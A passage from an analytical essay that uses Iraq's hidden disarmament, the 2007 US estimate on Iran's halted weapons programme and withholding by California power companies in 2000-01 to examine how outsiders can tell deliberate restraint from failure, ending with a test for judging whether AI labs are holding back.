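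Iraq destroyed the weapons in secret, along with the proof that they were gone, so when it eventually wanted inspectors to believe it, it had no records good enough to convince them. Its leaders had ordered staff to erase all evidence of the biological programme. Iraq later declared 157 bombs filled with biological agents, but Duelfer's team could confirm the destruction of only about 132. Some scientists would not account for missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces and feared his anger, according to *Why Intelligence Fails* by Jervis (2010), a political scientist who also reviewed intelligence failures for the CIA.

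### Why Saddam Hussein left the question open

After 1991, Saddam mainly wanted to end the sanctions and stay in power. For that he needed the UN to believe that he had disarmed, but he also wanted Iran to suspect that he had not. He thought that chemical weapons had stopped Iran's ground offensives in the 1980s, and that fear of his weapons had kept American forces from going beyond Kuwait in 1991. The National Security Archive (2013) released a declassified FBI record from June 2004 in which Saddam, by then a prisoner, gave fear of Iran as a main reason for misleading the inspectors.

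Saddam also meant to rebuild the weapons once sanctions ended. Duelfer found no written plan for this, and relied on aides who had understood it from years of working with Saddam and from his occasional remarks. Many of the aides expected to be prosecuted, and some blamed people who were dead or had fled. Saddam knew he was talking to an American interrogator. The evidence about motives is therefore weaker than the evidence that the weapons were gone, which also rests on searches and captured documents.

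Iraq also obstructed inspectors for reasons unrelated to bluffing Iran. Saddam feared that unlimited inspections would help the United States find and kill him. Officials did not want to hand over records of chemical attacks on Iranians in case someone used them in lawsuits, and the regime treated any private meeting between a scientist and a foreigner as a security threat. Jervis calls Saddam's policy "foolish and self-defeating" and finds it hard to understand even in retrospect, because the bluff could not stop an American attack and Iran was not eager for another war.

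### How missing evidence became proof

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies set out their joint judgments on Iraq's weapons in a National Intelligence Estimate. They wrote that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and mobile factories to make them, and had resumed making chemical weapons, of which it probably held up to 500 metric tons. The *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, a presidential panel that reported in 2005, traces how the agencies got all of these points wrong.

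Twelve years earlier the agencies had made the opposite mistake. In November 1990 they had detected no formal, coordinated nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and judged that it was unlikely to have a bomb before the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had been pursuing several ways of enriching uranium and had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected. They reasonably concluded that failing to detect a programme in Iraq was weak evidence that none existed.

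They then applied this lesson too broadly. By 1997 they thought that Iraq would need five to seven years after restarting work to make the material for a bomb. They had no firm evidence that it had restarted, but six years had passed since the war, and they said they could not be certain whether it already had. Iraq's estimated time to a bomb could therefore shrink without any new evidence.

The WMD Commission thought it was reasonable, given Iraq's record, to suspect that Iraq still had weapons, but it criticised analysts for letting that suspicion become a presumption. Analysts began to require evidence that Iraq did not have weapons, and some took contradictory information as a sign that Iraq was still concealing them. They also became less critical of evidence that Iraq did have weapons. Almost all their information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological factories came from one informant,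 codenamed Curveball, who had made it up.

The error is clearest in how analysts treated Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Most agencies concluded that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in ordinary rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. The commission concluded that they had built "a theory that almost could not be disproved", because they read both confirming and contradictory facts as support for it.

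The tubes were for rockets. According to Jervis, their specifications were suspiciously exact partly because Iraqi engineers were compensating for other faults in the rocket, which they could not fix without quarrelling with a crony of Saddam's who ran the programme. The US Army's experts, who had missed the Italian rocket that the Iraqis were copying, had added to the confusion by advising that the tubes were a poor choice for rocket bodies.

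The estimate called the aluminium tubes "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Department of Energy, which had the government's centrifuge experts, rejected the theory that the tubes were for centrifuges but still agreed with the conclusion. Its analysts must have thought that Iraq was using some other route, but nobody asked them which.

Under probability theory, an analyst cannot count both a discovery and the lack of one as evidence for the same belief. The probability the analyst gives before an inspection that Iraq is armed must equal the average of the probabilities they would give after a find and after an empty search, weighted by how likely each result is. So if a find would raise the probability, an empty search must lower it, though perhaps only slightly.

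Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst is initially 90% sure that Iraq is armed. She thinks an armed Iraq would hide its weapons successfully at any one site 90% of the time, while a disarmed Iraq would have nothing to find. Each empty site then multiplies the odds that Iraq is armed by 0.9. The probability falls only to 89% after one site, but to 52% after twenty and 28% after thirty. This assumes that the sites are independent. If Iraq learned of every inspection in advance and moved everything, twenty empty sites would be little more evidence than one. An analyst who believed that Iraqi concealment never failed could justifiably stay at 90% however many sites were empty, but she could never justify raising her estimate to 95% on the grounds that inspectors had found nothing.

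Obstruction is a different kind of evidence, because an armed Iraq might well obstruct inspectors more often than a disarmed one. Its strength depends on how much more often. The intelligence scholar James Wirtz told Defense Media Network that analysts saw Saddam doing himself serious political damage by impeding inspections and thought no rational leader would accept that with nothing to hide. But a leader without weapons also had reason to obstruct if he wanted Iran to think he had them or if he feared assassination, so obstruction was much weaker evidence of weapons than the analysts supposed.

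### Whether better analysis would have helped

The commission thought the agencies should have come much closer to the truth. Jervis is less sure. He argues that analysts who made no mistakes would and should still have judged that Saddam was pursuing forbidden weapons and probably had some. In his view, they should have said so with much less certainty and explained how little direct evidence they had.

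Jervis's reason is that the wrong answer was far more plausible than the right one. Saddam had used such weapons successfully, had the money and scientists to make more, and had no other obvious reason to deceive inspectors. Foreign intelligence services with different scraps of information reached the same general conclusion. Jervis thinks readers would have found Duelfer's account imaginative and unconvincing if it had been written before the war. Even the analysts who were right often relied on plausibility. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq was trying to buy uranium from Niger mainly because it thought Iraq would not risk a deal that was bound to be discovered.

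This justifies the analysts' initial assumption but does little to excuse their failure to revise it. The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, pointed out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had concluded in 1999 that there was no sign Iraq still had any practical ability to make material for nuclear weapons. Inspectors returned in late 2002. One of them recalls in SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* that the nuclear team visited many sites, interviewed scientists and followed up suspicions passed on by national governments. The inspectors found no active programmes to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

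Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, a review of Britain's official inquiry into the war, finds it puzzling that neither British nor American intelligence reconsidered its assessments in the last month before the invasion, when Saddam was finally cooperating. He suspects that by the end of 2002 American intelligence officers knew the war would happen whatever they wrote, and stopped doing serious work. The WMD Commission, however, found no evidence that political pressure had affected the assessments. A British memo from July 2002, reproduced by the National Security Archive, fits Jervis's suspicion better. In it, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service reports from Washington that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy".

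Jervis also points out that further inspections could never have proved that Iraq had disarmed. But a government deciding whether to invade did not need proof. Evidence that lowered the probability that Iraq still had weapons from 90% to 50% would have been useful.

### What the 2007 estimate said about Iran

A country that wants a nuclear weapon has to obtain the explosive material and design a device to set it off. Enriching uranium to make the material is slow and needs large plants, which can also make fuel for power stations. Design work is quicker and easier to hide. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Under pressure, Iran agreed in October 2003 to suspend enrichment and accept stricter inspections. In November the IAEA reported that Iran had repeatedly broken its reporting obligations, but that there was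 "no evidence" linking its undeclared work to a weapons programme. American intelligence later concluded that Iran had such a programme and was shutting it down that same autumn.

The American agencies did not notice the halt, and for several years they saw no reason to suspect one. In 2005 they judged with "high confidence" that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons (Carnegie Endowment, 2007). They made essentially the same judgment in a June 2007 draft of a new estimate. *CIA Support to Policymakers*, a case study commissioned by the CIA (Treverton, 2013), describes how new information then stopped the process just before the agency heads were due to approve the draft. They approved a very different version on 27 November, and the White House published the main judgments on 3 December.

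In the first of them, reproduced in World Politics Review's *NIE on Iran's Nuclear Weapons*, the agencies declared with high confidence that "in fall 2003, Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program". A footnote defined the programme as "nuclear weapon design and weaponization work" and covert work on converting and enriching uranium, but excluded "Iran's declared civil work related to uranium conversion and enrichment". So the agencies were not saying that Iran had stopped enriching uranium, which by then it was doing openly in defiance of the Security Council.

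US intelligence agencies were also less sure about the programme's status in 2007 than in 2003. Iran Watch's *U.S. National Intelligence Estimate on Iran Concludes that Iran's Nuclear Weapon Effort* (2007) notes that they had only moderate confidence that the programme had stayed inactive.

| Judgment in the 2007 estimate | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Iran halted its weapons programme in autumn 2003 | High |
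| It did so mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure | High |
| The programme had remained halted since | Moderate |
| Iran was at least keeping open the option of a weapon | Moderate to high |
| Iran currently intended to develop a weapon | "We do not know" |

Even strong evidence about a decision that leaders made in 2003 could reveal little about what they would decide in 2008. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2007) acknowledged in the estimate's scope note that, over ten years, intentions are harder to predict than capabilities.

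### The new evidence

The published judgments omitted their supporting evidence. In *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, a critique from the conservative think tank Heritage Foundation, Phillips (2008) complained that outsiders did not know what had prompted the reversal. Thomas Fingar, who oversaw the estimate, later wrote only that a long effort to collect more intelligence had produced important new streams of information in the first half of 2007.

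In December 2007, unnamed officials told The New York Times that American agencies had obtained notes of discussions among Iranian military officials who had worked on the weapon. They said the notes showed some of the Iranians complaining bitterly that their superiors had shut down the design work in late 2003. Like the German physicists at Farm Hall, the Iranians were apparently speaking among themselves, and their complaints are good evidence that the shutdown was a deliberate decision.

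Treverton reports that the agencies worried the new material might be Iranian disinformation, checked it repeatedly against the old, and added an annex setting out other explanations for it. The document ran to 140 pages with 1,500 source notes. The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, said he had kept two of the people responsible in his office for several afternoons, telling them to prove their conclusion. Unlike with the tubes, the agencies tried hard to find an explanation under which their new conclusion would be wrong.

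### The objections

Critics accepted that something might have stopped, but doubted that it mattered much. Iran was still enriching uranium, and its supply would determine how soon it could have a bomb. Treverton agrees that the estimate should have made this clear at the start. Others asked why Iran would keep developing ballistic missiles unless it meant to put nuclear warheads on them. John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the UN, asked whether the agencies really thought the estimate's first sentence was their most important finding and, if not, why they had put it first.

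President George W. Bush wondered whether the intelligence agencies had underestimated Iran because they were trying so hard not to repeat their mistake over Iraq. The question was fair, because their surprise in 1991 had led them to overestimate Iraq. But Treverton found that later information and fresh checks of the old information tended to confirm the main judgment that Iran had halted its programme, and senior intelligence officials repeated it until at least early 2012.

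Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, disputed the motive for the halt. He suggested that Iran's leaders had concluded that restraint was necessary because American troops had invaded two of their neighbours by the spring of 2003, one of them in the name of removing forbidden weapons. If he was right, a war based on a wrong guess about Iraq helped to bring about a halt in Iran that Washington then failed to notice. The agencies' phrase "international pressure" could also cover the invasions, and on either account Iran's leaders had decided to stop.

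The critics' most awkward question was how long the agencies would take to learn that work had resumed, given that they had taken four years to learn of the halt. The agencies were not sure that they would detect a restart quickly.

In its final assessment in December 2015, the IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some activities continued afterwards. The work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills, and the agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009. This broadly supports the American account of 2003, but "halted" seems too strong, because parts of the work went on for several years after the organised programme ended.

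### Visible activity and hidden decisions

In both countries, outsiders saw activity that would have looked much the same whether or not leaders had given up the weapons. Iraq bought tubes for its army's rockets. Iran suspended enrichment in 2003 and later resumed it, so an observer who judged weapons work by enrichment would have inferred that both had restarted. A state racing for a bomb would enrich uranium, and so would one that only wanted the option of building a bomb later.

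Private communications were much better evidence in Iran's case, but they were not always easy to interpret. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN about reports of Iraqis removing all traces of forbidden weapons. He presented this as concealment, but officials clearing up after a programme that had ended might have given similar orders. Jervis remarks that people would rightly have drawn very different conclusions if such reports had been about Canada. The Iranian notes were more useful because they reportedly referred to the decision itself. Only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions, and the WMD Commission thought doubts would have remained even if a spy had reached one of them.

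Both secrets lasted for years, as the table shows. Its third column gives the date when American intelligence or investigators reached the right conclusion.

| Decision | When leaders made it | When Americans established it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq destroys its hidden chemical weapons | 1991 | 2004 | About 13 years |
| Iraq ends its nuclear programme | 1991 | 2004 | About 13 years |
| Iraq abandons its biological programme | Late 1995 | 2004 | About 9 years |
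| Iran halts its weapons programme | Autumn 2003 | November 2007 | About 4 years |

The dates for Iraq are when Duelfer finished his work, after an army had occupied the country and his team could question its imprisoned leaders. But the IAEA had come close to the truth about the nuclear programme by 1999. Even a finding that came four years late would be useless to someone watching an AI lab, since the lab would have released several more generations of models by then.

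### How a state differs from a company

Governments spend heavily on spying on one another, and spying apparently uncovered Iran's decision. A lab's competitors cannot lawfully intercept its messages. No one has the right to inspect a lab as the UN inspected Iraq, with sanctions to punish refusal, and outside evaluators generally get access only by invitation. But a lab's researchers can resign and join a rival, whereas Iraq prevented its former nuclear scientists from leaving their jobs or the country. Courts, auditors and regulators can also demand a company's records.

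The stakes also differ for governments and labs. A government that wrongly believes an enemy has disarmed may one day face a nuclear weapon, so it has a reason to assume the worst. Assuming the worst about Iraq led to a war that killed 4,486 American and 318 allied troops, according to Time, along with many thousands of Iraqis. A lab that wrongly thinks a rival is racing will probably spend more and take less care. That could be dangerous if the technology is dangerous, but the lab's leaders can usually wait for better evidence.

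## California's power plants in 2000 and 2001: broken down or held back?

In the summer of 2000, wholesale electricity prices in California were nearly 500% higher than in the same months of 1998 or 1999. By the following June, rolling blackouts had hit the state on six days. Many power plants stood idle during the crisis. Their owners blamed breakdowns, but state officials suspected them of shutting down working plants to raise prices.

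The power companies, like AI labs, were private and competed in a market, and outsiders could not see why a given plant had stopped. If the officials were right, the companies' restraint was deliberate, but for profit rather than out of caution. Engineers inspected the plants, economists estimated how much the plants should have produced, and recordings of traders' phone calls eventually settled the question for a few of the incidents.

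### How a company could profit by shutting a plant

California opened its wholesale electricity market to competition in April 1998. The state's three big utilities sold most of their gas-fired plants to five companies, AES, Duke, Dynegy, Reliant and Southern (later Mirant), and then bought much of their power through auctions. Every seller in an auction received the same price, which depended on the most expensive plant needed that hour. Most households paid a fixed rate, so they didn't use less electricity when the wholesale price rose. On a hot afternoon, when nearly every plant was running, the loss of one could force the market to turn to a much more expensive one.

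In *A Quantitative Analysis of Pricing Behavior In California's Wholesale Electricity Market*, the economists Joskow and Kahn (2002) give the example of a company whose plants can produce 3,000 megawatts at a cost of $55 per megawatt-hour when the market price is $60.

1. If the company runs everything, it makes $5 on each megawatt-hour, or $15,000 an hour.
2. If it shuts half its capacity, it gives up $7,500 of that.
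3. When demand is high, the shutdown raises the price by $36. The company earns that on the 1,500 megawatts it still sells, which comes to $54,000.
4. It is therefore about $46,500 an hour better off. (Joskow and Kahn's own total is $42,750, because their table has a slightly smaller saving in running costs.)

When demand is lower, the same shutdown raises the price by only $3. The company then gains $4,500 but loses $7,500, so it would do better to keep running. Withholding therefore pays mainly when the system is already short of power. A company can also do it without any agreement with its competitors.

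A deliberate shutdown is easy to disguise because old plants nearly always have something wrong with them. A boiler tube may leak for weeks before it becomes dangerous, and the operator must decide when to shut the plant down and fix it. An operator who wants to sell power will try to keep the plant running until demand falls, but one who profits from stopping can shut it down at once, and the repair crew will find a real leak. The organisation that ran California's grid did not penalise companies for declaring a plant unavailable.

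### The inspection that found real faults

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity, investigated plants that had been out of service in December 2000. Its staff interviewed companies by telephone about roughly 60% of the reported outages. They also visited two companies' headquarters and inspected three plants, with consultants who knew how such plants worked.

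In every case they found genuine repairs or maintenance. The Los Angeles Times' *Audit Finds No Orchestration of Hikes* (2001) reported that FERC had found no evidence of companies timing outages to influence prices, and that the companies seemed to have paid extra to speed up repairs. FERC mostly blamed mechanical wear, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Regulators blame mechanical wear for off-line California plants* (2001). The plants were 30 to 40 years old, and their owners had run them much harder than in previous years. FERC also found that the highest prices in December came when relatively few plants were out.

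Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reviewed the inspection that June. GAO's *Results of Studies Assessing High Electricity Prices in California* (2001) concluded that FERC had not been thorough enough to clear the companies. Industry experts told the auditors that it was practically impossible to tell whether an outage was legitimate, because plants often run with physical problems and the timing of repairs is a matter of judgement. FERC also had no reliable records from earlier years, so it could not tell whether the number of outages was unusual. And it had not checked whether companies were withholding power in other ways, such as asking a price so high that nobody would buy.

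FERC replied that it had reported only that it found no evidence of withholding, which is different from finding evidence that no withholding took place. The distinction is sound, but GAO noted that one company's spokesman had already told a newspaper that the report supported the company's operating procedures.

FERC's inspectors were looking for faults, which they could expect to find whether a plant had broken down or was being held back. If almost every old plant has a fault, a leaking tube is about as likely in a deliberate shutdown as in an honest one. Its likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and visiting thirty plants instead of three would have helped very little.

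The GAO report mentions another possible cause. Some companies were reportedly refusing to run plants because California's utilities had not paid them for earlier deliveries. That would also have been deliberate restraint, but for a reason other than raising prices.

### How much electricity was missing

Joskow and Kahn estimated how much electricity the companies could have sold at a profit and compared it with how much the companies produced, without trying to determine why each plant had stopped. For most of the plants, they used hourly production records that the Environmental Protection Agency collects with its pollution data, so any outsider could have done much the same.

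Joskow and Kahn concentrated on June 2000. Plants normally come back from annual maintenance in May and early June, so they should have been reliable. Companies also did not yet know how high prices would go that summer, so they had little reason to save a plant's limited running hours for later. Joskow and Kahn picked out 96 hours when the price was high enough for almost any gas-fired plant to make money and the south-to-north power lines were not congested.

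In those hours, the large companies' plants in southern California could have produced 11,308 megawatts on average but produced 7,394. Part of the 3,913-megawatt gap was legitimate, because the grid operator pays some plants to stand by for emergencies. But even if the companies' plants had supplied all of the region's unused reserves, that would explain only 1,326 megawatts, leaving nearly 2,600. For breakdowns to explain the rest, about 24% of capacity would have had to be out of order, compared with a normal 7.5% for similar plants.

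The gap also varied greatly between companies. The idle shares below include any plants on standby.

| Owner in southern California | Capacity (megawatts) | Average output | Share idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES (Williams sold the power) | 3,967 | 2,735 | 31% |
| Dynegy | 2,834 | 1,492 | 47% |
| Reliant | 3,790 | 2,492 | 34% |
| Duke | 717 | 675 | 6% |

Duke had reportedly sold about 90% of its output in advance, so it would have gained little from a higher price in the daily auctions. Its plants ran almost all the time. Duke therefore serves as a small comparison group, though this method works better with many companies.

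Duke may also have been better at running plants. According to its own figures, the breakdown rate at its Morro Bay plant was 2.9%, compared with 11.1% when a utility owned it. But the rate at its Moss Landing plant was 3.7% under both owners, so better management cannot be the whole explanation. FERC's staff later accepted Duke's account of its outages from May 2000 to June 2001, according to the Electricity Forum's *FERC clears companies of intentional outages*.

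The method was inconclusive for northern California because the region's reserve requirement was more than large enough to account for all of the idle capacity there, which averaged about 580 megawatts.

Joskow and Kahn also estimated what the price would have been if every company had offered its power at cost. For June they got $65 to $75 per megawatt-hour, depending on the price of the pollution permits that plants around Los Angeles needed. The actual average was $120.

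Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002), in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, used a similar comparison to break down the increase in the state's wholesale electricity spending. Spending rose from $2.04 billion in June to October 1999 to $8.98 billion in the same months of 2000. They attributed 21% of the increase to higher production costs, such as more expensive gas. Another 20% was extra profit that companies would have earned even under full competition, because scarcity raises the price for cheap plants as well as expensive ones. They attributed the remaining 59%, about $4.1 billion, to market power, which is companies' ability to push prices above the competitive level.

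That 59% is what remains after Borenstein and colleagues subtracted everything they could measure. They acknowledge that it therefore includes "bad judgment and confusion" by companies and by the bodies running the market. They doubt these mattered much, because prices had stayed close to costs for long periods, which would be strange if the market had been badly run throughout. But errors that occurred only under pressure could have raised prices in the summer of 2000, so the figure is better evidence of how far the market was from full competition than of how much companies did on purpose.

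The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a more basic objection in 2003. Even the most expensive plant in a competitive market has to earn more than its running costs on average, or nobody would build it, so a price above running costs doesn't prove that anyone held back power. This objection weakens estimates based on prices, but it applies much less to Joskow and Kahn's count of idle capacity, since an owner trying to recover the cost of a plant would still want to run it when prices were high.

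### Harvey and Hogan's objections

Joskow and Kahn published a first version of their analysis early in 2001. Hogan and Harvey (2001) challenged it that April in *On the Exercise of Market Power Through Strategic Withholding*. Joskow and Kahn (2001) summarised the objections and replied with new calculations in *Identifying the Exercise of Market Power*.

One objection was that starting a steam plant for one very profitable hour can still lose money over the day, because the plant takes hours to warm up and has to keep running at a low level between peaks. Hogan and Harvey's example was the unit Alamitos 2, which ran at a loss on 17 June. Joskow and Kahn checked the other units on the high-priced days in June and found none that lost money over a full day, so Alamitos 2 was one case in 660.

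Hogan and Harvey also pointed out that companies must decide whether to start a plant before they know the price. A company that guesses too low will leave a plant idle during a profitable afternoon, which looks the same as withholding. Joskow and Kahn replied that honest mistakes should go both ways. Companies should also have sometimes started plants and lost money, but this almost never happened.

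This is a good reply, but it doesn't rule out excessive caution. A company might start a plant only when it was nearly certain of a profit. It would then rarely lose money and would often miss chances to run profitably, without any intention of raising prices. However, caution does not easily explain why expensive gas turbines ran on days when cheaper steam plants stayed off, or why so much capacity was idle on days when power was plainly short. On the five days in June with the highest demand, 2,400 to 3,000 megawatts were missing even after Joskow and Kahn allowed for reserves.

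The third objection was that the plants really had broken down. Joskow and Kahn answered that companies reported their own outages and had a financial interest in what they reported. But they conceded that they could not prove withholding at any particular plant, and that "all of the outages may have been forced". They argued that the gap was large enough that the companies should have to prove their breakdowns were real.

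Breakdowns at the normal rate would explain only about 850 of the missing 2,600 megawatts. That is a good reason to investigate and perhaps to change the market's rules, but it is not enough to convict Dynegy of deliberately shutting down a particular boiler on a particular day. Southern California Edison, a utility that had to buy this expensive power, commissioned Joskow and Kahn's research. The main data were public, though, and Joskow and Kahn complained that their critics had offered no competing estimate of the gap.

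The California Public Utilities Commission also investigated, looking at the five largest generating companies on 38 days of blackouts and other interruptions. Its staff and the grid operator agreed that the only way to establish that a company had withheld power at a given plant was to examine the evidence hour by hour. In response, the companies blamed the grid operator for the unused capacity.

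### What the traders said on the telephone

In 2002 FERC ordered a wider investigation and told Reliant to review its traders' recorded calls. Reliant reported its findings late that year. On 19 June 2000 electricity prices had unexpectedly fallen, and the company was losing money on contracts it had bought hoping prices would rise. The head of power trading told the traders to respond, and they cut the power they offered for the next few days.

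FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2003) shows how large the cut was. On weekdays in the previous two weeks, Reliant had offered an average of about 1,130 megawatts in the main auction, which sold power for the following day. For 21 and 22 June, it sold an average of about 130 megawatts, and in 25 of the 48 hours it sold nothing. Reliant did "discretionary maintenance" on the idle plants during that time, so an inspector visiting that week could have found crews doing real work. On the recordings, one trader says that "we decided that the prices were too low", and another says that everyone was excited to "play some market power".

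Reliant paid about $13.8 million to the auction's customers without admitting it had broken any rules. It also agreed to let independent engineers audit its outages for two years and send their findings to FERC before the company could review them. In 2004 a grand jury indicted a Reliant subsidiary and four employees. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Reliant Energy Services, Inc* alleges that they also spread false information about the plants' condition, and that buyers overpaid by as much as $32 million. The subsidiary later agreed to pay $22.2 million to settle the case, according to Law360's *Reliant Unit To Shell Out $22M Over Trading Episode*.

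There were already some signs in public data that something was wrong. In July 2001, more than a year before Reliant came forward, Joskow and Kahn published a list of the steam plants that had not run on each of fourteen high-priced days. Of those days, 21 June had the least southern capacity running relative to demand. Six Reliant units were idle that day, compared with two on 26 June. But AES and Dynegy also had several units off on 21 June, and readers could not tell from the list which of the three companies had a reason other than repairs.

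The second recording is of a trader at Enron, a Houston energy trading company that went bankrupt in December 2001. On 16 January 2001 the trader called a small power plant in Las Vegas and asked the staff to "come up with a reason to go down". The plant employee suggested maintenance, "like a forced outage type thing", and the trader called it a good plan. Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *New evidence* reports that the trader also told the employee not to take notes, because this would be "a word-of-mouth kind of thing". The Los Angeles Times' *Tapes Reveal Enron's Power Plant Rigging* reports that the planned excuse was a check on a switch in the steam turbine. The plant was off for several hours the next day, while blackouts cut power to about half a million homes and businesses in California.

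That plant could produce only 52 megawatts, far too little for its shutdown to stand out in an estimate of the thousands of megawatts missing across the state. Without the recording, the shutdown would probably have passed as an ordinary fault.

The trader who didn't want notes was speaking on a recorded line, because energy traders routinely taped their calls to keep a record of spoken contracts. The Enron tapes came out only because a public utility near Seattle, which was in a lawsuit with Enron, obtained 2,800 hours of recordings over FERC's objections. FERC said it wanted to protect criminal investigations, but the Los Angeles Times' *How a Small Utility Exposed Enron Traders* reports that FERC officials had not listened to the tapes themselves.

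The recordings show that companies sometimes shut plants for profit and called it maintenance, which makes the economists' interpretation of the larger gap more believable. But the recordings cover only a few days and plants, and they do not show how much of the missing 2,600 megawatts was deliberate.

### Why some changes separate two explanations and others do not

The economists in California knew a lot about what each plant cost to run, but outsiders often see only an industry's prices and output. Bresnahan (1982), in *The Oligopoly Solution Concept Is Identified*, showed that outsiders can still tell whether companies are competing or holding back, as long as demand changes in the right way.

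Suppose buyers pay a price of P = 100 − Q when the industry sells quantity Q. There are two possible industries.

In the first case, many companies compete. The marginal cost, meaning the cost of making one more unit, is 10 + Q, which rises as they produce more. They keep producing until the price, 100 − Q, equals the marginal cost, so they make 45 units and sell them at 55 each.

In the second case, a single company has the market to itself, and each unit costs 10 to make. To sell more, it has to lower the price of everything it sells. Its revenue is Q × (100 − Q), so one more unit adds 100 − 2Q. It stops when this added revenue falls to 10, the cost of the unit, which also gives 45 units at a price of 55. Competing companies with the same low costs would make 90 units, so the monopolist is holding back half of that output.

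Now suppose that buyers become richer and demand shifts up to P = 120 − Q. The competitive industry produces where 120 − Q = 10 + Q, and the monopolist produces where 120 − 2Q = 10. Both produce 55 units and sell them at a price of 65. They will match after any shift of this kind, because the monopolist always chooses a quantity at which P − Q = 10, which is the same as P = 10 + Q, the competitive industry's cost curve. Prices and quantities therefore can't be used to tell the two industries apart when demand changes in this way.

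The result is different if demand rotates, meaning that buyers become more or less sensitive to price. For example, demand could become P = 77.5 − 0.5Q. This line is half as steep as the original but passes through the same point, 45 units at a price of 55. The competitive industry stays at that point, because 77.5 − 0.5Q = 10 + Q still gives 45 units. One more unit now adds 77.5 − Q to the monopolist's revenue, so the monopolist produces 67.5 units and the price falls to 43.75.

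| Demand | Competitive industry | Monopolist |
|---|---|---|
| P = 100 − Q | 45 units at 55 | 45 units at 55 |
| P = 120 − Q (shift) | 55 units at 65 | 55 units at 65 |
| P = 77.5 − 0.5Q (rotation) | 45 units at 55 | 67.5 units at 43.75 |

The monopolist now holds back less because withholding a unit raises the price by only half as much as before. The competitive companies were not holding back, so they have no reason to change.

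In Bresnahan's general version, a number λ measures the degree of market power, from 0 under perfect competition to 1 for a perfect cartel. If demand only shifts, outsiders can estimate only one combination of λ and the slope of the cost curve, just as they could learn only productivity times share in the model of an AI lab. A rotation of demand lets them separate the two. Matsumura and Otani (2024) corrected a more general theorem that Lawrence Lau published alongside Bresnahan's, and showed that such rotations are necessary and sufficient for separating them.

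Selling power in advance has a similar effect to a rotation, because it reduces what a company gains from a higher price without changing its plants. That is why Duke's behaviour was informative. The price fall of 19 June instead gave Reliant's traders a new reason to raise prices. It didn't affect the company's boilers, yet the amount of power the traders offered fell by almost 90% within days. Anyone who had known about the trading losses and seen the bids could have guessed the cause without hearing the phone calls, but outsiders had neither piece of information.

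### The quick-recovery test for an AI lab

The equivalent for a lab is an event that changes its reason for restraint but not its ability. Suppose a lab has been holding back until it has a safeguard against some kind of misuse. Once the safeguard is finished, that lab can go back to full speed, while a lab that was simply failing stays behind because the safeguard doesn't help it.

A rule that binds every rival could serve the same purpose. A lab may hold back because it fears that its next release would push competitors to cut corners on safety. If a new law holds them all to the same safety standard, the lab loses much of that reason. The rule has to limit carelessness rather than speed, because a general speed limit would let a failing lab catch up just by slowing everyone else.

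The four invented labs compared earlier all make progress of about 60. Giving each of them 10% more resources is like shifting demand, and does not show which ones are holding back. Removing the reason for restraint, so that every lab spends the usual 80% on capability work, separates the labs that were holding back from the rest.

| Lab | At first | With 10% more resources | With no reason for restraint |
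|---|---|---|---|
| Able, holding back | 60 | 66 | 80 |
| Badly run | 60 | 66 | 60 |
| Somewhat badly run, holding back a little | 60 | 66 | 69 |
| Able, short of chips | 60 | 66 | 60 |

The size of the jump also indicates how much of the shortfall was deliberate. But outsiders cannot use this test to tell the badly run lab from the one that is short of chips. For that, they would need a different event, such as the end of the shortage.

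The speed of a recovery matters because a failing lab may eventually recover too. It first has to find out what is wrong, and may then have to hire new people and repeat a long training run. A lab that was holding back only has to reassign staff and chips it already has. If it has a finished but unreleased model, it could catch up in weeks. If its leaders stopped the research early, it might need a year or more. By then some of its best people may have left, and others may have lost their skills, as Iraq's nuclear scientists did after their programme ended. A fast recovery is therefore stronger evidence of restraint than a slow one is of failure.

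Outsiders can also reverse the test and look for an event that restores ability without removing the motive for restraint, such as the completion of repairs at a power plant. A company will restart the plant at once if it wants to sell electricity, but may leave it off if it wants high prices. The Electricity Forum's *California Sentiments Still Boiling* lists several allegations of this kind, including that Reliant kept a unit off for two days after completing repairs on 26 January 2001, when California was short of power. Outsiders could check such a claim with just a repair log and a production record. It is much harder to tell when an AI lab has fixed whatever made it unable to proceed.

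Lab leaders who know about the test can try to manipulate it. A lab whose training runs keep failing could say that it is waiting for a safeguard, fix its real problem in private, and then announce that the safeguard is ready on the day its new model works. To outsiders, this would look just like a quick recovery. The test is therefore much stronger when someone else controls the date, as with a new law, than when the lab decides that its own safeguards are good enough. This is a problem with treating OpenAI's return to releases in late 2026 as proof of earlier restraint. Outsiders should also write down before the event which labs they expect to recover and how soon, since almost any improvement can look quick if the starting date is picked afterwards.

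## Research that companies shelved: magnetic recording, exhaust cleaning and acquired drugs

Shelved research is harder to measure than the lost output of a power plant that its owner has shut down. Anyone with the pollution records can work out how much electricity the plant failed to produce, but outsiders may not know that a research project existed, let alone what it would have led to. Still, a historian found one case of shelved research in a company archive, a member of a cartel confessed to another, and economists inferred a third from the records of thousands of drug projects.

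### The recorder in the Bell archives

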